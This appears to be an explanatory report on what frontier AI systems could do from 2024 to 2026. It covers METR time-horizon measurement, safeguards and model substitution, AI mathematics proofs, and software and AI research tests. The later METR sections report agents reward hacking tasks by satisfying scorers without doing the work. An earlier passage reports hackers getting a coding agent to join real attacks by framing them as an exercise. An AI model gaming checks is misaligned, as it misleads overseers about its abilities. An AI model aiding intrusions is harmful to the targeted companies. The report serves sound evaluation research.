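# What frontier AI systems could do in 2024–2026: strategy, persuasion, hacking, research, paid work and AI development

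## What counts as a power-relevant capability, and how it is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o was a frontier model. By November 2026, the frontier models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Between those dates, academics, governments and the companies themselves tested such models on tasks ranging from exam questions to stock trading. Some of these tests are relevant to power-relevant capabilities, which are skills that a person, a company, a state or the AI system itself could plausibly turn into money, access, influence or control if they had them at a very high level.

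Most testing has focused on six such capabilities. Strategic reasoning, or planning against opponents who are also planning, helps win negotiations and conflicts, which gives the winner some control over what others can do. Persuasion brings influence over voters and buyers, and sometimes access, since an employee who believes a caller's story may hand over a password. Offensive hacking, or breaking into computer systems without permission, gives access directly and can bring in money through theft or ransom. Research produces discoveries that their owner can sell or, in the case of weapons, use as a threat. Paid work, trading and running a business bring in money, which can buy much of what the other capabilities provide. AI development differs from the other five because whoever can build better AI gains more of all of them.

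The words "at a very high level" matter in the definition because several of these skills are useful only to someone who is better than the opposition. For example, a trader who understands markets better than the average person but worse than other traders loses money.

### Better than whom

AI test results usually come with a comparison to people, who may be average members of the public, professionals in the field, or the best in the world. Chess ratings illustrate how far apart these groups can be. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A player rated 2,000 can expect about 95% of the points against a club player rated 1,500, but under 1% against someone rated 2,830, which is roughly world-champion level. "Superhuman" properly means better than the best humans at the task, so the player rated 2,000 is far from superhuman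 despite easily outscoring the club player.

Even professionals differ widely in how long they take to do the same task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used real coding problems from their own organisation, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. If a maintainer needed 20 minutes for a fix, a contractor would need between 100 minutes and six hours. An AI that took one hour would be faster than any of the contractors but would take three times as long as the maintainer.

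A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task, so comparing a model with it supports a claim only about that group and that task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of language models that by 2018 exceeded human performance on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

### Models, agents and safeguards

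A model by itself takes in text or images and puts out text. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a computer, a browser or code. The software that gives the model those tools, along with memory and instructions, is the harness (many researchers say "scaffold"), and it can change a score considerably. When METR moved its tests to a new software platform, it ran five models on the same tasks under both set-ups. The length of task that GPT-4o could complete with a 50% success rate fell from 9.2 minutes under the old set-up to 6.0 under the new one. It fell from 94 to 78 minutes for o3, a later OpenAI model, and rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The error bars overlap heavily, and the difference in task scores was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3, but it seems safest to treat any agent's score as a result of the model and harness together.

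Safeguards also make capabilities harder to measure. Companies train their public models to refuse certain requests and add filters on top. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has fewer limits and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), when Fable blocks a request, an earlier Opus model answers instead. Testing Fable's hacking skill through the public service would therefore partly measure an older model.

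This affects tests with no obvious connection to hacking. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Fable's score excluded nine tasks on which the substitute model had taken over, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

In a safeguards-off test, evaluators run the model without the refusals and filters that apply to public users. The result indicates what the developer, or a thief who had copied the model, could do with it. A test with safeguards on indicates what the public can do with it. The two results can differ widely for the same model, most of all in hacking.

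### The time horizon

Most test scores are percentages of some set of questions, and percentages from two different sets do not compare. Kwa and colleagues proposed human working time as a common unit. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Their 170 tasks ranged from spotting which of four files is a shell script (three seconds) to programming jobs of up to 30 hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to the passes and failures:

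p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t the task's human time, h the agent's 50% horizon, and b the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. Every doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^b. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. To get the 80% horizon, set p = 0.8. Then 1/p − 1 = 1/4, so

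exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)) = 1/4

b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4

t = h · 2^(−ln 4 / b)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) has the same formula in natural logarithms, with a slope β. The two versions agree when b = β · ln 2.

Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite, for example. The ratio is 10.7, which has a base-2 logarithm of 3.42, so the slope b is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.4. With that slope, the curve predicts success on about 96% of attempts at one-minute tasks, 71% at one hour, 43% at eight hours and 26% at 30 hours. Because the decline is so gradual, an agent like this will sometimes finish a job that takes a person several days and sometimes fail at one that takes a minute.

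The slope is flatter than usual. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average at roughly 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon under the formula. This fits the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues had found in earlier models. Some of the flatness may come from how the curve is fitted. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which generally lowered 80% horizons. Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, METR tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this raised the model's success rate, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

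The 289-minute figure is also imprecise. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and its author, who helped create the measure, says they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The measure is weakest for long tasks. In the enlarged suite that METR introduced in early 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist time and cost more than a million dollars.

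A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average success rate across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so a two-hour task may take an experienced insider much less time.

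Horizons also vary by subject. METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning that a system is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that frontier horizons had reached about a working week by November 2026 and were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, but those figures may not hold for every kind of task.

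### Kinds of evidence

Timed software tasks are one of several kinds of evidence, and each kind balances control and realism differently. In a controlled test, researchers can choose the task, repeat it and vary one thing at a time. A realistic test must use a task that somebody actually needed done, including the complications that came with it.

Automated tests are the most controlled kind of measurement. They use tasks that a program can check quickly, so evaluators can run a new model on hundreds of them and compare it with last year's. They leave out anything a program cannot check. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) lists differences from real work that METR itself concedes, among them that its tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and seldom require an agent to economise on resources. Tests also become less useful as models approach the highest achievable score.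 *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, in 2020, and that scores have clustered between 88% and 93% since 2024. They can hardly go higher, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

A simulation adds an environment that responds to the model's actions. Examples include cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks), war games, and negotiations among several models. Experimenters can replay the same crisis many times, but the stakes are imaginary, and a model that escalates a simulated war might behave differently in a real one.

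Measuring persuasion requires experiments on people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to talk with a model, a person or nobody, then compare what the volunteers believe or do. Random assignment makes the cause of any difference fairly clear. But the volunteers have agreed to listen, often for pay, while a real campaign must spend much of its effort getting people to listen.

Much professional work has no answer key, so researchers use expert graders. A common measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which experts judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as a paid professional's. Expert grading is slow and partly subjective, but it can assess work that automatic scoring cannot, such as the design of new AI tests. In a November 2026 study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models design such tests. METR's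 researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Other researchers let agents act in a laboratory or a market and check the outcome, such as whether a protein binds or whether a trading account grows. These tests are close to real-world use, but each run takes time and money, so researchers do few of them, and a few weeks of trading profit may be luck.

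Field studies follow people using AI in their ordinary jobs to measure uplift, the gain in human performance or speed from using AI. The better ones assign access at random. Because these studies test people working with AI, they provide little evidence of what the AI could do alone, and the model tested is often out of date by the time a study is published.

Company data cover far more real work than any experiment, but outsiders can rarely check them, and the companies choose what to publish about products they sell. METR was a partial exception in 2026, when it had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. However, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind one of METR's main estimates from the public version.

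Real incidents are completely realistic, but researchers control none of the conditions. Mediasat reports that hackers attacked seven companies in August 2026 using Cursor, a coding agent, which they got to help by presenting the operation as an exercise. This shows that such attacks can happen against real defences, but not how many similar attempts failed or how much of the work the humans did.

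### The main models by date

OpenAI's top model is Astra, and Sol is a cheaper one for everyday work. Google names its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements and describes Carbon as the most capable. The autumn 2026 dates below for Anthropic and Google come from TecAdmin (2026), a trade site. At the end of the period, no model led on every measure. Mynavi News reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60, while OpenAI's own comparison on professional work ranked Astra first.

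| Date | Model | Developer | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 50% time horizon of 6 to 9 minutes, depending on the harness |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Its first "reasoning model", trained to work through a problem before answering |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 50% horizon of about an hour |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | Second-generation reasoning model |
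| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 50% horizon between two and four hours, depending on the task suite |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | The worked example above |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 50% horizon of about 12 hours, near the limit of METR's tasks |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Early version on METR's chart from May 2026, beyond the range of reliable measurement |
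| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | First of the Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | One underlying model with two sets of safeguards |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Hydrogen and Neon followed within nine days |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | Both at OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity |

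## Mathematics: from contest medals to open problems

Mathematics is probably the research field where AI systems had gone furthest by late 2026. Its progress is also the easiest to follow, because mathematicians have long ranked problems by difficulty, from school exercises to questions with million-dollar prizes. In mid-2024, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI, according to *FrontierMath* by Epoch AI, a research institute that builds AI tests. In November 2026, proof-checking programs accepted an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

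### Problems with known answers

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems, each worth seven points. Contestants must write full proofs, so a score depends on who marks them. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems, marked the proofs. The systems had some advantages over the pupils. People translated the problems into a formal language for them, and the systems took up to three days over some solutions, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems. *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper in November 2025, according to the Lean FRO's timeline, so the result has passed peer review.

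A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. In 2026, companies claimed perfect scores, so the contest could no longer measure further progress.

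FrontierMath was meant to last longer. Its problems are original and range from advanced undergraduate level to current research, according to systems-analysis.ru, a reference wiki. Most have a final answer that a program can check. On Tier 4, the hardest level, the best score in July 2025 was about 5% of 50 problems, or two or three. Epoch then replaced the set with a corrected one of 43 problems, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, missing one. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but faults could explain most of the rise only if nearly all of the original 50 problems had them.

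### What a proof checker guarantees

Open problems have no answer key, so it is easy to overstate what an AI system has solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had instead found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

By 2026, companies were backing many of their claims with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author, human or AI, writes out a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is. Some loopholes remain, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists them. An author can assume axioms beyond the three that Mathlib, Lean's main library,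 relies on, mark a gap with the word "sorry" and continue as if the step were proved, or hand part of the checking to the compiler, which means trusting far more code than the kernel. A Lean command that lists a theorem's axioms exposes all three. No command can check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, so somebody has to read it.

The reading takes some care. Lean evaluates 2 − 3 in the natural numbers as 0, and 1 divided by 0 also as 0, so a formula that looks like the one in the textbook may be easier to prove. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. In words, it is:

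If ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The exclusion of 1 looks odd because the usual statement doesn't have it. The real zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the line rules out the value invented for 1. A specialist can check this in a minute but must also check the definition of ζ it depends on. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they wrote the formal theory and the statement. A journal accepted their paper in June 2025, well over a year before anyone had a proof of the statement, so nobody can have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

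### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website. In August 2026, 652 were unsolved. Some of his problems are central to subfields, while others had attracted little attention and were solved with modest effort, so a count of Erdős problems solved by AI is not very informative.

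Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this. Bloom chose 65 of the open problems he considered most difficult and interesting, stated as 68 formal conjectures. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It could not use the internet, but it had a computer algebra system and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the text of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A conjecture counted as solved only if the model produced a complete Lean proof or disproof of exactly the statement it was given.

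GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five. One of the five was problem 1, about sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts.

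Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but Epoch spent over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, because nearly all the money went on failed attempts. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, while 172 attempts on most of the other problems produced no solutions. It is hard to be sure with numbers this small, but a given model and set-up seems to solve most problems either almost every time or almost never, and trying again helps with only a few.

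Epoch notes that the Lean requirement makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that nobody had added to Lean's library.

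The score was also soon out of date. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release in early October. The release contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results among them. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The release is strong evidence that a company's best internal system could do far more than a public model on $300 a problem, but poor evidence of how often that system succeeds. As Epoch had complained a month earlier, AI companies disclose little about how many problems they try or what they spend.

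Success also depends on someone choosing the right problem for a model. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems, including whether "nonsofic" groups exist, a question in algebra. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which were already available, then proved the same result in ordinary chat windows. Knowing that a solution is within reach is a considerable hint, so these repeats don't show that the older models would have found the proof first.

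### Navier–Stokes: who did what

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and one of them asks whether these equations can break down. Can a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reach infinite speed in a finite time? For a fluid of constant density, the equations can be arranged to give the external force:

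f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the force applied from outside. The fluid must also be incompressible, meaning that the divergence of u is zero. It is easy to write down a velocity that becomes infinite and calculate the force that would produce it, but normally that force becomes infinite or jagged too. For the solution to count as a breakdown, the terms on the right that become infinite must cancel so precisely that f stays smooth throughout.

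On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had found such a solution, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The official problem has four versions. In A and B, a fluid with no external force always stays smooth, and in C and D, a fluid under some smooth force can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D.

Much of the strategy came from two people outside the company, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had developed a method of stacking infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that the combination has a singularity. By 2023 they had used it on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But they lacked a smooth force, because combining the layers made it ragged. Both OpenAI and a rival pair, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University,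 relied heavily on this work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told the magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

OpenAI's staff chose the target and managed the search. On 1 September they heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set agents to work on all the open ones, along with some easier questions. They gave different versions of Navier–Stokes to separate groups of agents. After nearly 100 agents solved an Euler problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged variety between the groups, and used Codex to collect each group's best ideas, which they shared with the others. They also switched to a better-trained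 version of the model partway through.

A group of around 10,000 agents did the remaining mathematics, reaching a proof about 88 hours after the first launch. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written some 130 billion tokens (word fragments). GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, well above the value of the prize, which the company doesn't intend to claim. OpenAI says its staff's follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If so, the staff supplied direction and computing power, and the agents worked out a step that specialists had not managed.

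Buckmaster disputes the origins of the result. He appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from work that he and Alpöge did using OpenAI's models. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The company thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's usage helped improve its models, but concedes that it cannot rule this out. It also points out that the two Euler results differ, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved the version with an external force and OpenAI's agents had solved the one without.

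Specialists think the Navier–Stokes proof is correct but have learned little from it so far, according to a Bulgarian news report, *AI реши задача на 90 години*. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, found it very hard to gain any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it might help the field after serious rewriting. Some mathematicians think the proof avoids the real question by using an external force, according to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a breakdown with no external force.

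### The Riemann hypothesis

The same day, Alpöge announced a bigger result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than √x. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note but no full proof in ordinary mathematical language.

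Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one of Claude's contributions. The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A longer chain tightens the bound on the error in the prime count, but the difficulty of controlling the chain grows with the square of its length. Claude suggested a length of √x, at which the two effects balance and the bound is the size the hypothesis requires. Alpöge admits he has a limited command of some of the mathematics involved.

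After a day of checking, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the Mathlib library, certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved to reject any invalid proof. They used an inert copy of the proof so that hidden code in the original files could not interfere. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two other tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Anthropic researchers released a 76,000-line version a few days later.

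The lack of a formal check mattered for a rival proof that Ravi Vakil of Stanford also announced on 20 November. Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent months on the long manuscript, without AI, and another mathematician had been reviewing it for much of that time. About eight hours after the announcement, Vakil added that several people, with help from AI models, had found problems in the proof, according to Playtech.ro's *Un matematician anunță că a rezolvat cu ajutorul AI o problemă veche*.

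OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, was harder to check than the one about the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had to review the formal statement as well. The Millennium problem has two parts, and OpenAI claims only the first, that the theory is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists confirmed that the formal statement, written in Lean, matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

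| Claim | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Olympiad silver, Google DeepMind (2024) | Refereed |
| Ten open problems, OpenAI (August 2026) | Machine-checked; not refereed when announced |
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force, OpenAI (September) | Machine-checked; specialists think it correct; origins disputed |
| 722 manuscripts, OpenAI (October) | Many machine-checked, the rest unverified |
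| Yang–Mills, first part only, OpenAI (October) | Machine-checked; physicists confirmed the statement; written proof unpublished |
| Navier–Stokes with no force, Alpöge and Buckmaster (November) | Awaiting independent confirmation |
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge with Claude (November) | Machine-checked, statement included; not refereed; prize undecided |

The Clay Institute requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a prize, so it could not award one before late 2028.

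### From proofs to research in general

Based on these results, AI systems can find some proofs that the best mathematicians had looked for and missed. It is much less clear that they are superhuman at research more broadly, because mathematics has features that most research lacks.

The most obvious is cheap and certain checking. A developer can train a model on any number of problems if a program can mark the answers, and can set thousands of agents searching if success is easy to recognise. There are also no experiments to run. Had the 10,000 agents been working on a question in biology, each would have needed a laboratory to find out whether its idea worked. This seems to me a strong objection to

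 any straight extrapolation to the experimental sciences, but the Navier–Stokes run weakens it a little. By OpenAI's account, the agents had their proof before the Lean work began. They must have had some way of telling good arguments from bad ones without a finished formal proof, and an ability like that might carry over to fields with no proof checker.

The breadth of the work is also evidence for transfer, because combining distant specialisms is useful in any science. In March 2026, Terence Tao of UCLA said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In a preliminary review of the proof, he found that it appears to use the full power of modern work in two large fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. According to Quanta Magazine, one of the earlier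 AI solutions to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to it before, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told the magazine that the models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

Forecasters have also been too cautious. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a panel of experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. These misses are a reason for some suspicion of confident claims that AI will stall outside mathematics.

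However, people posed all of these problems and stated them precisely. Much of research is deciding what to ask and noticing when a question is bad. Early users of GPT-6.2 Astra praised it for hard proofs, and one said it finished a project he had spent two months on with another model. Many users also complained that it misread what they wanted. In thezvi's summary, it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". These anecdotes were gathered within days of the release, but they fit a pattern of uneven abilities, with much more skill at proving things than judgement.

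Mathematicians also want proofs to impart understanding as well as certainty, a view set out in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a joint statement of the field's values. Maynard was "super excited" about the Riemann result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University expects that a proof accepted by Lean will very probably satisfy him, but he still has to do the work of understanding it, according to HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. Until people or other models have done that work, a 17-million-line proof adds one very reliable fact and few reusable ideas. The results also have little direct practical value. The Navier–Stokes singularity has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules, though one of the ten August results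 is relevant to a type of cryptography.

The second part of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, would be a better test of originality. For the first part, OpenAI's model could build on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers began in the 1980s, much as the Navier–Stokes agents could build on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Edward Witten, the physicist who helped write the official problem, knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", but says that guess may turn out to look foolish.

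## Timed tests of software and AI research skill

Programming, like mathematics, is easy for AI systems to practise because a computer can check much of the work. Automated tests can show within seconds whether code runs and does its job, but there is no equally quick way to check whether a research idea deserves a month of computing. Building better AI takes both good code and good ideas, and by late 2026 agents were much better at writing code than at developing research ideas.

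### How METR builds and runs its suite

The best-known timed tests are METR's. The original suite combined three task collections: HCAST, which covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity; RE-Bench, a few day-long problems in AI research engineering; and 66 short software tasks. Each task must be self-contained and have a success criterion that a program can check.

Such tasks are hard to write well. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it added 73, removed 15 and updated 53. It usually removed or updated a task because the description was confusing, the scoring program had an error, or agents could get the points without doing the work. In 26 of the 53 updates, METR changed its estimate of how long the task takes a person.

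METR first tries a model on a small separate set of tasks, so that staff can choose a harness and fix spurious failures. It then starts six runs of each task, about 1,000 in total, each with a limit on time and tokens. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review each flagged run before METR decides its score. The process takes at least one to two weeks. METR then fits the curve described earlier to the results and the human times to get the time horizon.

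### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
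| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Every row but the last uses METR's January 2026 figures on the enlarged suite. These predate the March correction to its curve fitting, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee. It is wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

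The table shows that horizons are growing, but the estimated rate depends on the starting year and the choice of tasks. Horizons doubled every 196 days measured from 2019 (3.6-fold a year) and every 89 days measured from 2024 (about 17-fold a year). On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days (about tenfold a year). The enlarged suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. For example, the estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR tested fewer models on the enlarged suite, so the comparison isn't exact, but a modest change of tasks clearly had a large effect on the headline trend.

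### The update of November 2026

By the autumn, the suite was too easy for the best models. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks, TH2. According to Newsroom America, it includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. The 3.6-month doubling time reported with the working-week horizon means that the horizon grows tenfold a year.

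These numbers fit reasonably well with the earlier ones. Going from 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 to 40 hours a year later is a 7.5-fold increase, or 2.9 doublings at one every 4.1 months. The intervals are too wide for the difference between 3.6 and 4.1 months to be meaningful.

Human times are a more serious problem, because those for the longest tasks are mostly estimates. If all the human times were double their true values, the horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would not change, because old and new models would gain by the same factor. If only the times for long tasks were doubled, a series that moved from short tasks to long ones within a year would show one doubling too many. Measured growth of 3.3 doublings a year would really be 2.3, and the doubling time would be just over five months instead of 3.6. Estimates that are too low would have the opposite effect.

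Cheating can affect the result even more. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Counting it as a failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly gave a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating it had detected. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which equals well over a year of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. Two of the three figures are also far above the 16 hours that METR considered measurable at the time. It would be a mistake to quote any one of them as the model's horizon.

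### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also included tasks with no automatic score. In one, models designed AI tests, and METR's staff reportedly found none of their work useful. In another, according to Newsroom America, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That skill is relevant to AI development because a researcher reading a proposal also has to recognise a bad argument without being able to look up the answer.

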